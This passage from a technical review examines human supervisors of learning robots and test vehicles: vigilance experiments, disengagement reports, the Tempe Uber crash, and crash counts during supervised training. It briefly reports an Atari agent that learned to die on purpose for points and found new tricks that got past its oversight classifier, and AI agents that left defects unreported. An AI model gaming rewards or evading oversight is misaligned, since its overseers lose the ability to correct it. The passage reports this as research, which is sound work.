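In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues repeated the test in the same simulator with nine people, who each completed two four-hour sessions. These participants were distracted only 12% of the time. They were better paid than Hart's and scored low on a test of proneness to boredom, and either could explain the difference. They were less attentive in the second session than in the first. Several said they now knew the interface and felt less need to watch it. The same could happen to people who supervise the same robot every day.

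### When errors are rare

Long watches and rare events usually go together, but in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) varied how often hazards appeared while keeping sessions to about half an hour. People watched dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long, and said whether they had seen a hazard. After each answer, the screen showed whether they were right. For one group of 16, hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in another. For a second group of 32, the rates were 10% and 1%.

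| Clips with a hazard | Hazards missed | Missed hazards per 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | 91 |
| 10% | 36.6% | 37 |
| 4% | 39.7% | 16 |
| 1% | 56.9% | 6 |

The share of hazards that people missed tripled from the top row to the bottom row, but the number they missed fell sharply. The 1% figure is the least certain because each person saw only five hazards in that session.

When hazards went from 50% of clips to 4%, participants' sensitivity hardly changed, but their criterion for reporting a hazard rose from 0.24 to 0.99 and false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Minimizing total errors would have required raising the criterion from 0 to about 1.26, so participants made roughly 60% of that adjustment. This adjustment was poor only because missing a road hazard is much worse than a false alarm. Telling participants about the effect and urging them to look for the rare hazards made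 no significant difference.

The effect of hazard frequency depended on feedback. When the screen no longer marked each answer as right or wrong, people missed 26.6% of hazards at the 4% rate and 23.6% at the 50% rate, which is not a clear difference. When the screen flagged only the hazards they had missed, they missed 25.6% at the 4% rate and 16.1% at the 50% rate.

A supervisor who lets a robot's odd movement continue soon learns whether it was harmless, but one who takes over may never find out whether the robot would have recovered. Supervisors therefore see many occasions on which doing nothing was right and little proof that their takeovers were necessary, which could raise their criterion for taking over. A missed error that ends in a visible failure would lower it again.

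That second effect may be short-lived. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people who oversaw tasks done by AI agents, some of which contained defects that the agent did not report. Immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and participants could take their time over each task, but Ebinger and colleagues saw a similarly brief rise in drivers' attention around a failure.

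### Tired, bored or reluctant

Researchers disagree about why detection declines. On the resource account, watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than the brain can restore it, so adding work should make detection worse. If the boredom account is right and the watcher's mind wanders because they have too little to do, adding work should improve detection.

In the follow-up with 60 drivers, detection was worse when stopped cars appeared more often and when drivers couldn't predict which side of the road the cars would be on. Greenlee's group took this as support for the resource account. But the harder conditions lowered detection throughout the drive and didn't make it decline significantly faster, so the experiment doesn't show that harder monitoring tired drivers more quickly.

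Mishler and Chen asked some participants eight spoken questions during the drive. People who answered general-knowledge questions caught 98.0% of hazards, compared with 94.5% for people who got no questions. Questions about the road scene didn't help. If attention simply ran out, neither kind of question should have helped, and if people were simply bored, both should have. Mishler and Chen conclude that both processes operate, and that the road questions relieved boredom but drew people's eyes away from the hazards. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it to fit the result and have not tested it separately.

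The third account is that people start the task expecting too many signals, then raise their criterion for responding as they learn the true rate. According to the National Academies' review, the decrement often involves a higher criterion with no loss of sensitivity, and true losses of sensitivity occur mainly in very demanding tasks. In Mishler and Chen's experiment, both sensitivity and the criterion changed. Hazards were nearly twice as frequent in the practice session as in the main drive, so some of the shift in criterion may have come from participants correcting their expectations.

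Gawron describes a more worrying version, the "vicious circle", in which a watcher who reports fewer signals concludes that signals are rarer, becomes more reluctant to report them, and reports fewer still. This should happen even without feedback. But Kosovicheva and colleagues found almost no difference between rare and common hazards when they withheld feedback on each answer, at least over half an hour.

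A supervisor who watches a robot learn from the start sees many errors at first and few later, and the evidence on how this affects attention conflicts. According to Gawron, the performance of operators who train with frequent signals declines more steeply during a watch, because they expect too many signals. The National Academies cite several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals later detected more than people who had trained with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the test. Both could be true if training with frequent signals helps people detect more at the start of a watch, even though their performance then declines faster. Neither finding comes from people watching a machine that gradually improves.

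### Is the decrement a product of the laboratory?

Some critics doubt that the vigilance decrement is as general as laboratory results suggest. Hancock blames displays that bore people and take away their sense of control. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* includes his explanation in its list of possible causes, along with long watches and rare events. Other critics point out that people who monitor things for a living often have breaks that experiments leave out.

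Several results support the critics. The National Academies describe experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In one simulation of unmanned aircraft, the decline disappeared when participants could destroy the threats they detected. This result is encouraging for human gating, where the person who notices an error also acts on it. *Mind the road* reports no overall change in response times over a simulated drive, although responses slowed slightly when people supervised the car and stayed about the same when they drove it.

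Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, reply with evidence from workplaces. They cite a recent review of military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work, in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes. Among lifeguards, experience and the number of swimmers changed the size of the decline but did not remove it. They accept that laboratory results don't always carry over to the workplace and that feedback, task structure and experience all affect the decline.

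Sharpe and colleagues probably overstate how much time on task affects performance. The effects in their review often had a partial eta squared above 0.70, which they read as meaning that time on task explained most of the variation in performance. But partial eta squared leaves out stable differences between people, so it can be high even when those differences are large. In Mishler and Chen's experiment, it was only 0.13 for detection. Sharpe and colleagues also suggest that attention may have a biological ceiling that training and motivation cannot raise, but they call this an open question.

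The reply makes it hard to dismiss the vigilance decrement as an artefact of dull displays. The critics have a stronger case about its size and timing, which vary so much between tasks that no laboratory curve can predict how well a robot supervisor will perform after an hour.

### How long to watch a learning robot

No published study appears to have measured how takeover delay changes with time on task in robot learning. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded when people took over during training, and data of this kind could help answer the question. Neither their supervisor model nor that of Zhu and colleagues includes the time spent watching. Zhu's model could represent a decline in attention if its error threshold α rose during the session, but someone would have to measure how fast it rises.

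It is risky to assume a particular curve for how a person's performance changes over time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that divides decisions between a person and a machine. It simulates a person who warms up and then tires, with fatigue coming only from the tasks assigned to them. Under human gating, the person keeps watching while the machine works, and the vigilance experiments suggest that this watching itself causes performance to decline.

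Many training sessions are also less monotonous than a vigilance experiment. In *I3L* (2026), three operators supervised a robot arm learning to hang mugs, with 25 attempts each per round. Over three rounds, the operators' cumulative share of control fell from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9%, and from 16.4% to 14.7%, but 45% to 60% of all attempts still needed at least one takeover. An operator who has to step in on about every second attempt acts far more often than one watching for a one-in-a-hundred event, and each takeover interrupts the watching with a period of active control.

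The experiments on rare hazards become more relevant when a policy works for long stretches without help, or when one person watches several robots. In those cases, a laboratory should expect supervisors to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even early in a session and even if they know about the effect. Breaks and attention checks might help, but these experiments don't establish a safe session length. Most of the decline usually comes in the first half hour, but some tasks show a decline within minutes and the aircraft simulation showed its main decline much later, so even a 25-minute session may not be safe.

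If takeover delays grow during a training session, the supervisor may be losing attention, or the remaining errors may be subtler. Ordinary training logs would not show which, because the learner changes while the supervisor tires. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by running a fixed policy and introducing the same errors at random times, often for some supervisors and rarely for others. It would have to record when each error first became visible and count the errors that nobody caught.

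## Field records of safety drivers

Companies that test unfinished driving systems on public roads usually employ safety drivers, who sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over when the automation errs. They do this for whole shifts. As in the attention experiments, the watches are long and errors are rare, but on the road a missed error can be fatal. Safety drivers' work has produced the largest real-world record of human gating under risk, though most of the data come from the companies themselves, which also decided what to report.

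### Reaction times in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to report each year how often their test cars left autonomous mode, an event called a disengagement. A disengagement can start with a warning from the car or with the driver's own decision, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). In the early years, companies also had to report how long the driver took to assume control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). These times appear only in the reports from 2015 to 2017.

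Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first set of reports, which covers 460,097 autonomous miles from September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times. Other companies gave only upper limits, such as "less than 1 second", which Dixit and colleagues left out.

| Company | Timed system failures | Mean reaction time | Standard deviation |
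|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 165 | 0.83 s | 0.53 s |
| Mercedes-Benz | 487 | 0.84 s | 0.90 s |

The means are almost identical, but the spreads differ. If the times are lognormal, about 4% of Google's times and 8% of Mercedes-Benz's exceed 2 s.

The pooled mean of 0.84 s is less than a third of the 2.72 s average in takeover experiments, partly because safety drivers are trained and their job is to watch the road. California also measured reaction time from the moment the car alerted the driver to a failure, which excludes the time a driver needs to notice an unannounced error. A supervisor under human gating has to catch failures that come with no alert, and this measure does not cover them. On city streets the most common reaction time was only 0.37 s, which suggests that some drivers were already moving when the alert came.

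Within this limit, the two companies can be compared. Mercedes-Benz drove about 1,739 miles, and its drivers met a timed system failure every 3.6 miles on average, while Google's drivers met one about every 2,600 miles. Failures were some 700 times rarer at Google, yet the average response to an alert was no slower. The companies used different cars, roads and drivers, so this is only weak evidence that people can respond quickly to a rare alarm. The comparison does not test whether they would notice a rare error without an alarm.

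Within each company, reaction times rose slightly as the fleet covered more miles. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to drivers' growing trust in the automation. The correlations were 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. The software also changed as the miles accumulated, and the kinds of failure that remained probably did too.

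Banerjee, Jha and colleagues added a second year of reports in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, bringing the total to 1,116,605 miles and 5,328 disengagements. They found an average reaction time of 0.85 s and a long tail of slow responses. Volkswagen reported one reaction time of nearly four hours, which Banerjee and colleagues suspect is a mistake. That value would add 2.7 s to the mean even if averaged over all 5,328 disengagements, so the 0.85 s average must exclude it.

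The second study's dataset contains the first's, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The same overlap probably explains why three studies listed in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) all report averages between 0.83 and 0.87 s.

### Which takeovers companies reported

Test drivers could take control whenever they felt it necessary, including for comfort. Google reported these manual takeovers only when safe operation had required them, and it used a simulator to judge what would have happened otherwise. It reported 69 takeovers in the first year, according to Dixit and colleagues. Thirteen would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. Google classed the other 56 as safety-critical for reasons such as failing to yield to a pedestrian.

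Those 13 cases, about one averted collision every 33,000 miles, are the closest thing in the California data to a count of successful rescues from silent failures. Google's cars also had nine accidents in the same period, all of which Dixit and colleagues list as the other party's fault. If a quicker takeover could not have prevented any of the nine, Google's drivers caught all 13 dangerous errors, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as 21%. Fault is also a poor guide to whether a quicker takeover would have helped, since a quick supervisor can sometimes avoid a collision that someone else causes.

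In February 2016, after the reporting period, a Google car sideswiped another vehicle because its software wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would give way. The car was still in autonomous mode, so the driver had not taken over in time.

Other companies counted disengagements differently. Volkswagen reported 260 in almost 15,000 miles, all of them automatic. It probably logged only the car's own requests, since it seems unlikely that its drivers never chose to take over. Bosch and GM Cruise described all their disengagements as planned tests, although Banerjee and colleagues believe that the disengagements arose naturally. They also warn that companies can interpret "failure" and "safe operation" in ways that lead to underreporting, and that nobody can estimate its scale from the reports.

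Banerjee and colleagues calculate one accident for every 127 disengagements, but this ratio doesn't measure how often takeovers fail. In seven of the 12 accidents that Dixit and colleagues list, the automated car was standing still when another vehicle hit it. In three others, the driver had switched to manual control moments before the collision. Those three could include late takeovers, but the table doesn't show when the danger first became visible.

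Even a prompt takeover can end in a crash. Banerjee and colleagues describe a case in which a Waymo prototype was yielding to a pedestrian but had not stopped. The driver took control as a precaution and braked, and a car changing lanes hit the Waymo from behind.

Later reports contain far fewer disengagements. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Waymo and Cruise each drove more than a million miles over two years, with about one disengagement per 10,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, a driver would encounter one about every 400 hours, or once in 50 eight-hour shifts. The attention experiments suggest that such rare errors are the easiest to miss, but by then companies no longer had to report reaction times.

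### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division, with one safety driver aboard, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

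| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an object partly in its lane | Looking down |
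| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 s | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 s later.

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

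Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the safety driver was supposed to recognise a real emergency and take over, but the car gave no alert that the pause had begun. If a crash then seemed unavoidable within the system's braking limit, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

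The driver reacted about 1 s after looking up, an ordinary reaction time. She had spent the previous 5 s looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

The safety driver had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 s without a break. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment during that driving, there would have been about a one in three chance that she was looking away.

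The safety driver's attention was divided from the start, so this does not look like a vigilance decrement. She had been looking towards the console and handling something there before she reached the public road, and the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes since the last disengagement.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the same driver took manual control 3 s after an alert that the system was disengaging. This was much slower than the California average, but the alert may have been an early notice that required no hurry, so the two times are not strictly comparable. Still, she did respond to that alert, and in the crash she got none until 0.2 s before impact.

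### How much time an attentive driver had

NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The 2 s estimate counts from when the car came out of a curve, since drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane. The 4 s estimate counts from when the system first detected her.

These figures seem to slightly understate how long the driver could have waited before braking. The board appears to have subtracted the 2.1 s that a full stop takes from the time to impact, but a braking car covers half the distance in that time that it would at constant speed. With the board's figures for speed and braking, the car could have stopped in about 21 m. It was 74 m away when it left the curve, travelling at 20 m/s, so the driver could have waited about 2.6 s before braking fully. Counting from the first detection, she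 could have waited about 4.3 s.

Either way, a supervisor who was watching would probably have taken over in time. Suppose that delays without an alert follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1.8 s, the earlier estimate from driving experiments, and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The takeover would be late in 16% of cases if the pedestrian became noticeable at the end of the curve, and in 2% if she was noticeable from the first detection.

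Video can understate the time a driver had to react. The pedestrian becomes visible in the car's recordings only about 2 s before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that people could see much further than was visible in the recordings. In a police test, an officer in the car spotted a colleague dressed like the pedestrian from 637 feet (194 m) away.

### Supervising the supervisor

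The board named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's supervision. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more test cars. The board concluded that the change increased the driver's workload and removed someone who might have noticed the hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

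Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 drivers who had broken its phone rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because Uber reviewed recordings so selectively, these numbers don't measure how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed recordings of the driver in the crash.

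The board attributed her long distraction to automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a machine that seldom fails. This explanation fits the experiments, but one crash cannot establish it, because nobody knows whether she would have watched the programme in a less reliable car.

The crash cannot give a useful accident rate either. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if every trip covered the full loop. One death in that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate between one per 100,000 miles and one per 22 million. This range is also biased because it covers only the route where the death occurred, not Uber's other test routes.

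Uber's other records are no more informative about takeovers. They list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode from September 2016 to March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. In another incident, the driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. That takeover may have prevented a worse collision, but it appears in the records only as a crash.

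### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Tesla launched its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator NHTSA about a petition alleging that the cars speed near schools, gives an estimate of 1,000 Tesla robotaxis by October 2026. Calculating a crash rate for supervised driving would also require the number of miles driven with an observer aboard, which can't be determined from the number of cars.

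Some recent crash records involve people supervising remotely. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed four more crash reports with the regulator, including one classified as a remote operator collision. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in the regulator's latest crash reports.

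The labels alone don't show whether a remote operator caused such a crash, took over too late to prevent it, or stepped in afterwards. The crash reports also don't give the total number of remote takeovers, because a takeover that prevents a crash does not produce a report.

Motorhead also reports 950 crashes with airbag deployment involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the first nine months of 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier. Ordinary drivers, not paid monitors, were supervising those cars. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles driven, but the share of driving in cities also grew, from 36% to 42%. Even if the crash rate rose, the cause could therefore be harder roads rather than less attentive drivers.

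### When a safety driver counts as a safeguard

Before testing on public roads, a company can set out a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the test is safe enough. The company has to show that its drivers can handle the kinds of failure its system produces, and that they stay alert given how often those failures occur. Having a person behind the wheel is not enough, because that person may react too late, or react in time but do the wrong thing.

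Some safety engineers argue that a moderately mature system can be more dangerous to test than a cruder one, because the driver's attention may decline faster than the failures do. Only when failures are very rare does the system's own reliability compensate. The following values are illustrative:

| Miles between dangerous failures | Failures the driver does not handle | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
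| 10 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 500,000 |

The first improvement makes failures 100 times rarer but doubles the crash rate, because the driver becomes 200 times more likely to mishandle each one. On this argument, a company should tighten supervision as its system moves from immature to moderately mature, and repeat the safety analysis as the failure rate changes. Uber instead went from two people to one, although it cited operational efficiency and the simpler tablet as its reasons.

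The argument depends on how steeply the share of mishandled failures rises. This cannot be determined from the California reports, because they contain reaction times to announced failures and a selected set of successful takeovers, but no count of the silent failures that drivers missed without a crash.

Industry guidance concentrates on selecting, training and managing drivers. The main document, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), known as J3018, covers people who sit in prototype cars with Level 3 to Level 5 automation. SAE advises companies to pair new testers with experienced ones, tell testers about software changes that affect the car's behaviour, and report unexpected behaviour consistently so that engineers can find its cause. Engineers may adjust the software during a test only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable.

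J3018 incorporates a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. AVSC (2019) recommends closed-course training with injected faults, tests of attention, continued monitoring and refresher training. Injected faults have an advantage over road records because the instructor knows exactly when each fault began and can count the ones a driver misses.

AVSC also states that the test driver's sole responsibility is the safe operation of the vehicle. The Tempe driver's job did not meet this standard because she also had to record events on the tablet. A supervisor's job in human-gated robot learning does not meet it either, because the supervisor also teaches the robot.

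J3018 does not cover remote test drivers, because too little was known about that kind of testing in 2020. It also leaves out how companies should collect and keep data on drivers' performance. A company can therefore follow the guidance without producing records that show how often its drivers take over too late.

SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (July 2026) added a procedure for examining and certifying individual test drivers. An examination can show that a person knows how to take over, but not whether they will be watching on an ordinary shift. Uber's training already included a written test and a driving test. The Tempe driver had completed this training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance.

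## Collisions and near-misses in human-gated training

California requires companies that test automated cars to report some of what their safety drivers do. Researchers who train robots under human gating usually have no such duty, and their papers concentrate on how well the finished policy performs alone. That performance doesn't show how many collisions happened during training while a supervisor was watching, because a policy can pass its final test without a collision after a training run that had many.

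### HG-DAgger on a real car

Kelly and colleagues tried HG-DAgger on a real car, but the road and the parked cars it had to weave between were simulated. The expert could see the simulation and drove with an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals. The expert took control from the learner by turning the wheel and handed it back by pressing a button. A separate safety driver monitored the car throughout training and testing.

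This arrangement split the supervisor's two jobs between the expert, who taught the learner, and the safety driver, who protected the car and any real people nearby. If the expert took over too late, the car would hit a simulated obstacle and nobody would be hurt. Some tests still had to stop because real pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area.

After training, each policy drove through the same five obstacle layouts without the expert's help:

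| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are results for the trained policy. Kelly and colleagues do not report how many collisions, road departures or safety-driver actions occurred during training, so the experiment does not show how safe training was.

The test was also small, since the published rates imply that each policy drove only about 1 km, or little more than three minutes at 5 m/s. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre has a 37% chance of completing 1 km without any, so the result does not show that HG-DAgger collides less often than the other two. The six road departures after behaviour cloning are harder to attribute to chance. Kelly and colleagues caution that the limited data weaken the statistical significance of these results.

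Kelly and colleagues recorded the learner's "doubt" at every takeover. The learner was a group of neural networks, and its doubt was high when their outputs disagreed. They averaged the doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers to set a risk threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started with doubt below the threshold and 7.5 when it started with doubt above it. The doubt recorded at takeovers therefore helped predict where the policy was likely to fail.

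The doubt threshold depends on when the expert takes over. If doubt rises as the car drifts, it will be higher at a slow takeover than at a prompt one, which makes the threshold too lenient. Kelly and colleagues found that raising the threshold by a fairly small factor caused dangerous areas to count as safe.

### Games that waited for the supervisor

An older paper, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), did report failures during supervised training. A person oversaw programs that were learning to play three Atari games by trial and error. Each game had one defined catastrophe that the program must never cause: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

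At each step, the person saw the program's proposed action and either let it through or blocked it. If they blocked it, the game received a safe action instead and the program received a penalty. This phase lasted about 4.5 hours. Saunders and colleagues then trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions, and it oversaw the program for another 12 to 24 hours.

Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders.

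In both results the games were paused while the person decided, so they do not show that people can react in time. In Pong, the person took an average of 0.8 s to judge each observation. Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second, so if the program chose an action every four frames, the game was running about 12 times slower than usual. No action took effect until the person allowed it, so the takeover delay in game time was always zero. A moving car or robot arm cannot be paused like this, and Saunders and colleagues say that their scheme is unsuitable for inherently fast tasks.

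The experiment also included only catastrophes that the right action could avert at the last moment, so it was never too late to prevent one when the person judged an action. It excluded failures like those in ordinary Pong, where a player may lose a point because of an error made hundreds of frames earlier.

While the person was watching, the Pong program attempted 120 catastrophes in about four hours, or one every two minutes. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted about one per 100,000 observations. At 0.8 s per observation, a person would see one attempt every 22 hours, and Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. The Blocker had replaced the person by then, so the experiment did not test whether people catch such rare errors.

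The program kept making rare attempts because it was still learning. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices. A learner still in training can therefore return to an error it seemed to have dropped, so a supervisor cannot safely stop watching after a long stretch without errors.

In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths but did not eliminate them. The program had learned to die at the right moment so that it could replay the first level and score more points. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick. After 16 million frames, the program learned another version, waiting in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to catch it, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

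Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 human-labelled frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Two of the researchers had acted as overseers, and they made these mistakes even though the game was slowed down for them. Time pressure is therefore not the only reason supervisors make mistakes.

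### Crashes in simulated driving

Some studies of simulated driving report how often the car crashed during training under a supervisor who had to react in real time. Li and colleagues tested HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), a method that learns from takeovers. The supervisor kept both hands on a steering wheel and took control by pressing a paddle beside it. The researchers counted each collision with a vehicle or obstacle as one violation. They recorded about 30 violations in 50 minutes, or one every 100 s, although the supervisor was driving for more than a quarter of the time.

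*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method, PVP, in the same simulator, with a keyboard. PVP gives a high value to the supervisor's actions and a low value to the learner's actions that the supervisor overrode. The table compares the two studies. IWR is a variant of HG-DAgger that gives more weight to takeover data. SAC-Lagrangian, PPO and TD3 are reinforcement learning methods that learn by trial and error with no supervisor.

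| Study | Method | Crashes in training | Steps | Crashes per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | HACO | 30 | 30,000 | 1.0 |
| | HG-DAgger | 38 | 50,000 | 0.8 |
| | IWR | 77 | 50,000 | 1.5 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,840 | 1,000,000 | 1.8 |
| | PPO | 24,340 | 1,000,000 | 24.3 |
| Peng and colleagues | Person driving alone | 39 | 30,000 | 1.3 |
| | HG-DAgger | 56 | 51,000 | 1.1 |
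| | IWR | 52 | 45,000 | 1.2 |
| | PVP | 77 | 40,000 | 1.9 |
| | HACO | 130 | 40,000 | 3.3 |
| | TD3 | 1,740 | 1,000,000 | 1.7 |

Per step, HACO crashed a little more than half as often as the safest reinforcement learning method, and PVP crashed slightly more often than TD3. Li and colleagues describe HACO's crash total as two orders of magnitude better than those of the reinforcement learning methods, but those methods ran for 33 times as many steps.

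Human supervision still greatly reduced the number of crashes needed to train a good driver. PVP produced a policy that reached its destination in 86% of tests after 77 training crashes, while TD3 reached 70% after 1,740. Most of this reduction came from learning in fewer steps. The supervisors may also have prevented many crashes that an equally inexperienced learner would have had alone. The averages over a million steps cannot show whether they did, because they include long periods when the unsupervised learners were more skilled.

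Even a person driving alone, with full control, crashed regularly in this simulator, which makes that crash rate a useful baseline. HG-DAgger's rate was slightly lower, but people supplied 76% of its data. In Li and colleagues' study, 30,000 of the 50,000 steps for HG-DAgger and IWR came from demonstrations recorded beforehand. If all 38 HG-DAgger crashes happened in the remaining 20,000 steps, the rate was 1.9 per 1,000 steps instead of 0.8.

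A rough calculation separates the learner's crashes from the supervisor's. During PVP training, the person controlled about 14,600 steps. At the crash rate of a person driving alone, they would have crashed 19 times in those steps. The other 58 crashes would then have happened during 25,400 steps of learner driving, or one every 44 s. This probably overstates the learner's share, since people take over in difficult situations, where they would crash more often than usual.

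The same method, HACO, also had a crash rate three times as high in the second study as in the first. The controls and the people differed between the studies, and human drivers alone had 0.39 crashes per trip in the second and 0.16 in the first. Most of the human-supervised baselines were also single runs. Crash counts therefore reflect the supervisor and the controls as much as the learning method.

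HACO's learner chooses its actions partly at random, and the resulting erratic driving may have contributed to HACO's high total. When Peng and colleagues added similar randomness to PVP, supervisors reported that the car constantly wobbled and that it was hard to respond when it suddenly headed for the roadside. In signal detection terms, the wobble lowers the supervisor's sensitivity, because the start of a dangerous swerve looks like the learner's normal driving. Peng and colleagues removed the randomness from PVP partly for this reason.

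Zhu and colleagues observed late takeovers in this kind of training, but these crash totals do not measure how often they happen. A crash could follow a late takeover, an error the supervisor never noticed, or the supervisor's own bad driving. The totals also exclude near-misses and cars that left the road without hitting anything.

Sessions in both studies also lasted about an hour at most, with at least three hours of rest afterwards, so they provide little evidence about supervisors who watch for a whole day.

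Both groups used simulators to avoid putting people at risk, as did *HAIM-DRL* (2024), which builds on their methods. The clearest crash counts therefore come from simulation, and the rates may not carry over to real cars.

Crashes are easy to count in a simulator, but papers do not always include the counts in their main results. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) plots crashes per trip during training, while its main comparison of methods lists the amount of human data and the trained policies' test scores.

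### What real-robot papers report

Real robots have no automatic way to count crashes, and recent papers mostly measure learning. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* reports how often the trained policies completed four tasks, how far they got when they failed, and how often they made unnecessary recovery movements. It gives no figures for collisions, emergency stops, damage or late takeovers during training.

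The researchers trained 21 starting policies and collected ten correction episodes for each on a real robot arm. In half of these 210 episodes, the operator watched the robot directly and took over when an error had happened or seemed likely. Recordings of those 105 episodes could show how many takeovers came before an error and how many came after.

Their count of unnecessary recovery movements covers only successful attempts by the trained policy and deliberately excludes recoveries from real errors, so it does not fill this gap.

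Other papers emphasise similar measures. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) plots episode length, success rate and the share of human intervention during training. The share of intervention is a poor guide to how many errors the operator noticed, because an operator following the recommended procedure would see many errors and deliberately leave them alone. Under that procedure, the operator does the whole task for the first three to five episodes, then lets the robot explore until time runs out, and steps in for a whole episode only after five failures in a row.

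*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes training two mobile robots from scratch, each in about 15 minutes. One task was to follow a person, and the robot had to learn to make an emergency stop if someone suddenly stepped in front of it. How often the supervisor has to stop the robot during such training and how close it comes to the person both matter, but the finished policy's success rate measures neither.

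A takeover can also create a hazard. *ROVE* (2026) cites a study of robot hands in which a mismatch between the operator's pose and the robot's made the fingers jump at takeover. A log that counts only completed takeovers would record such a takeover as a success.

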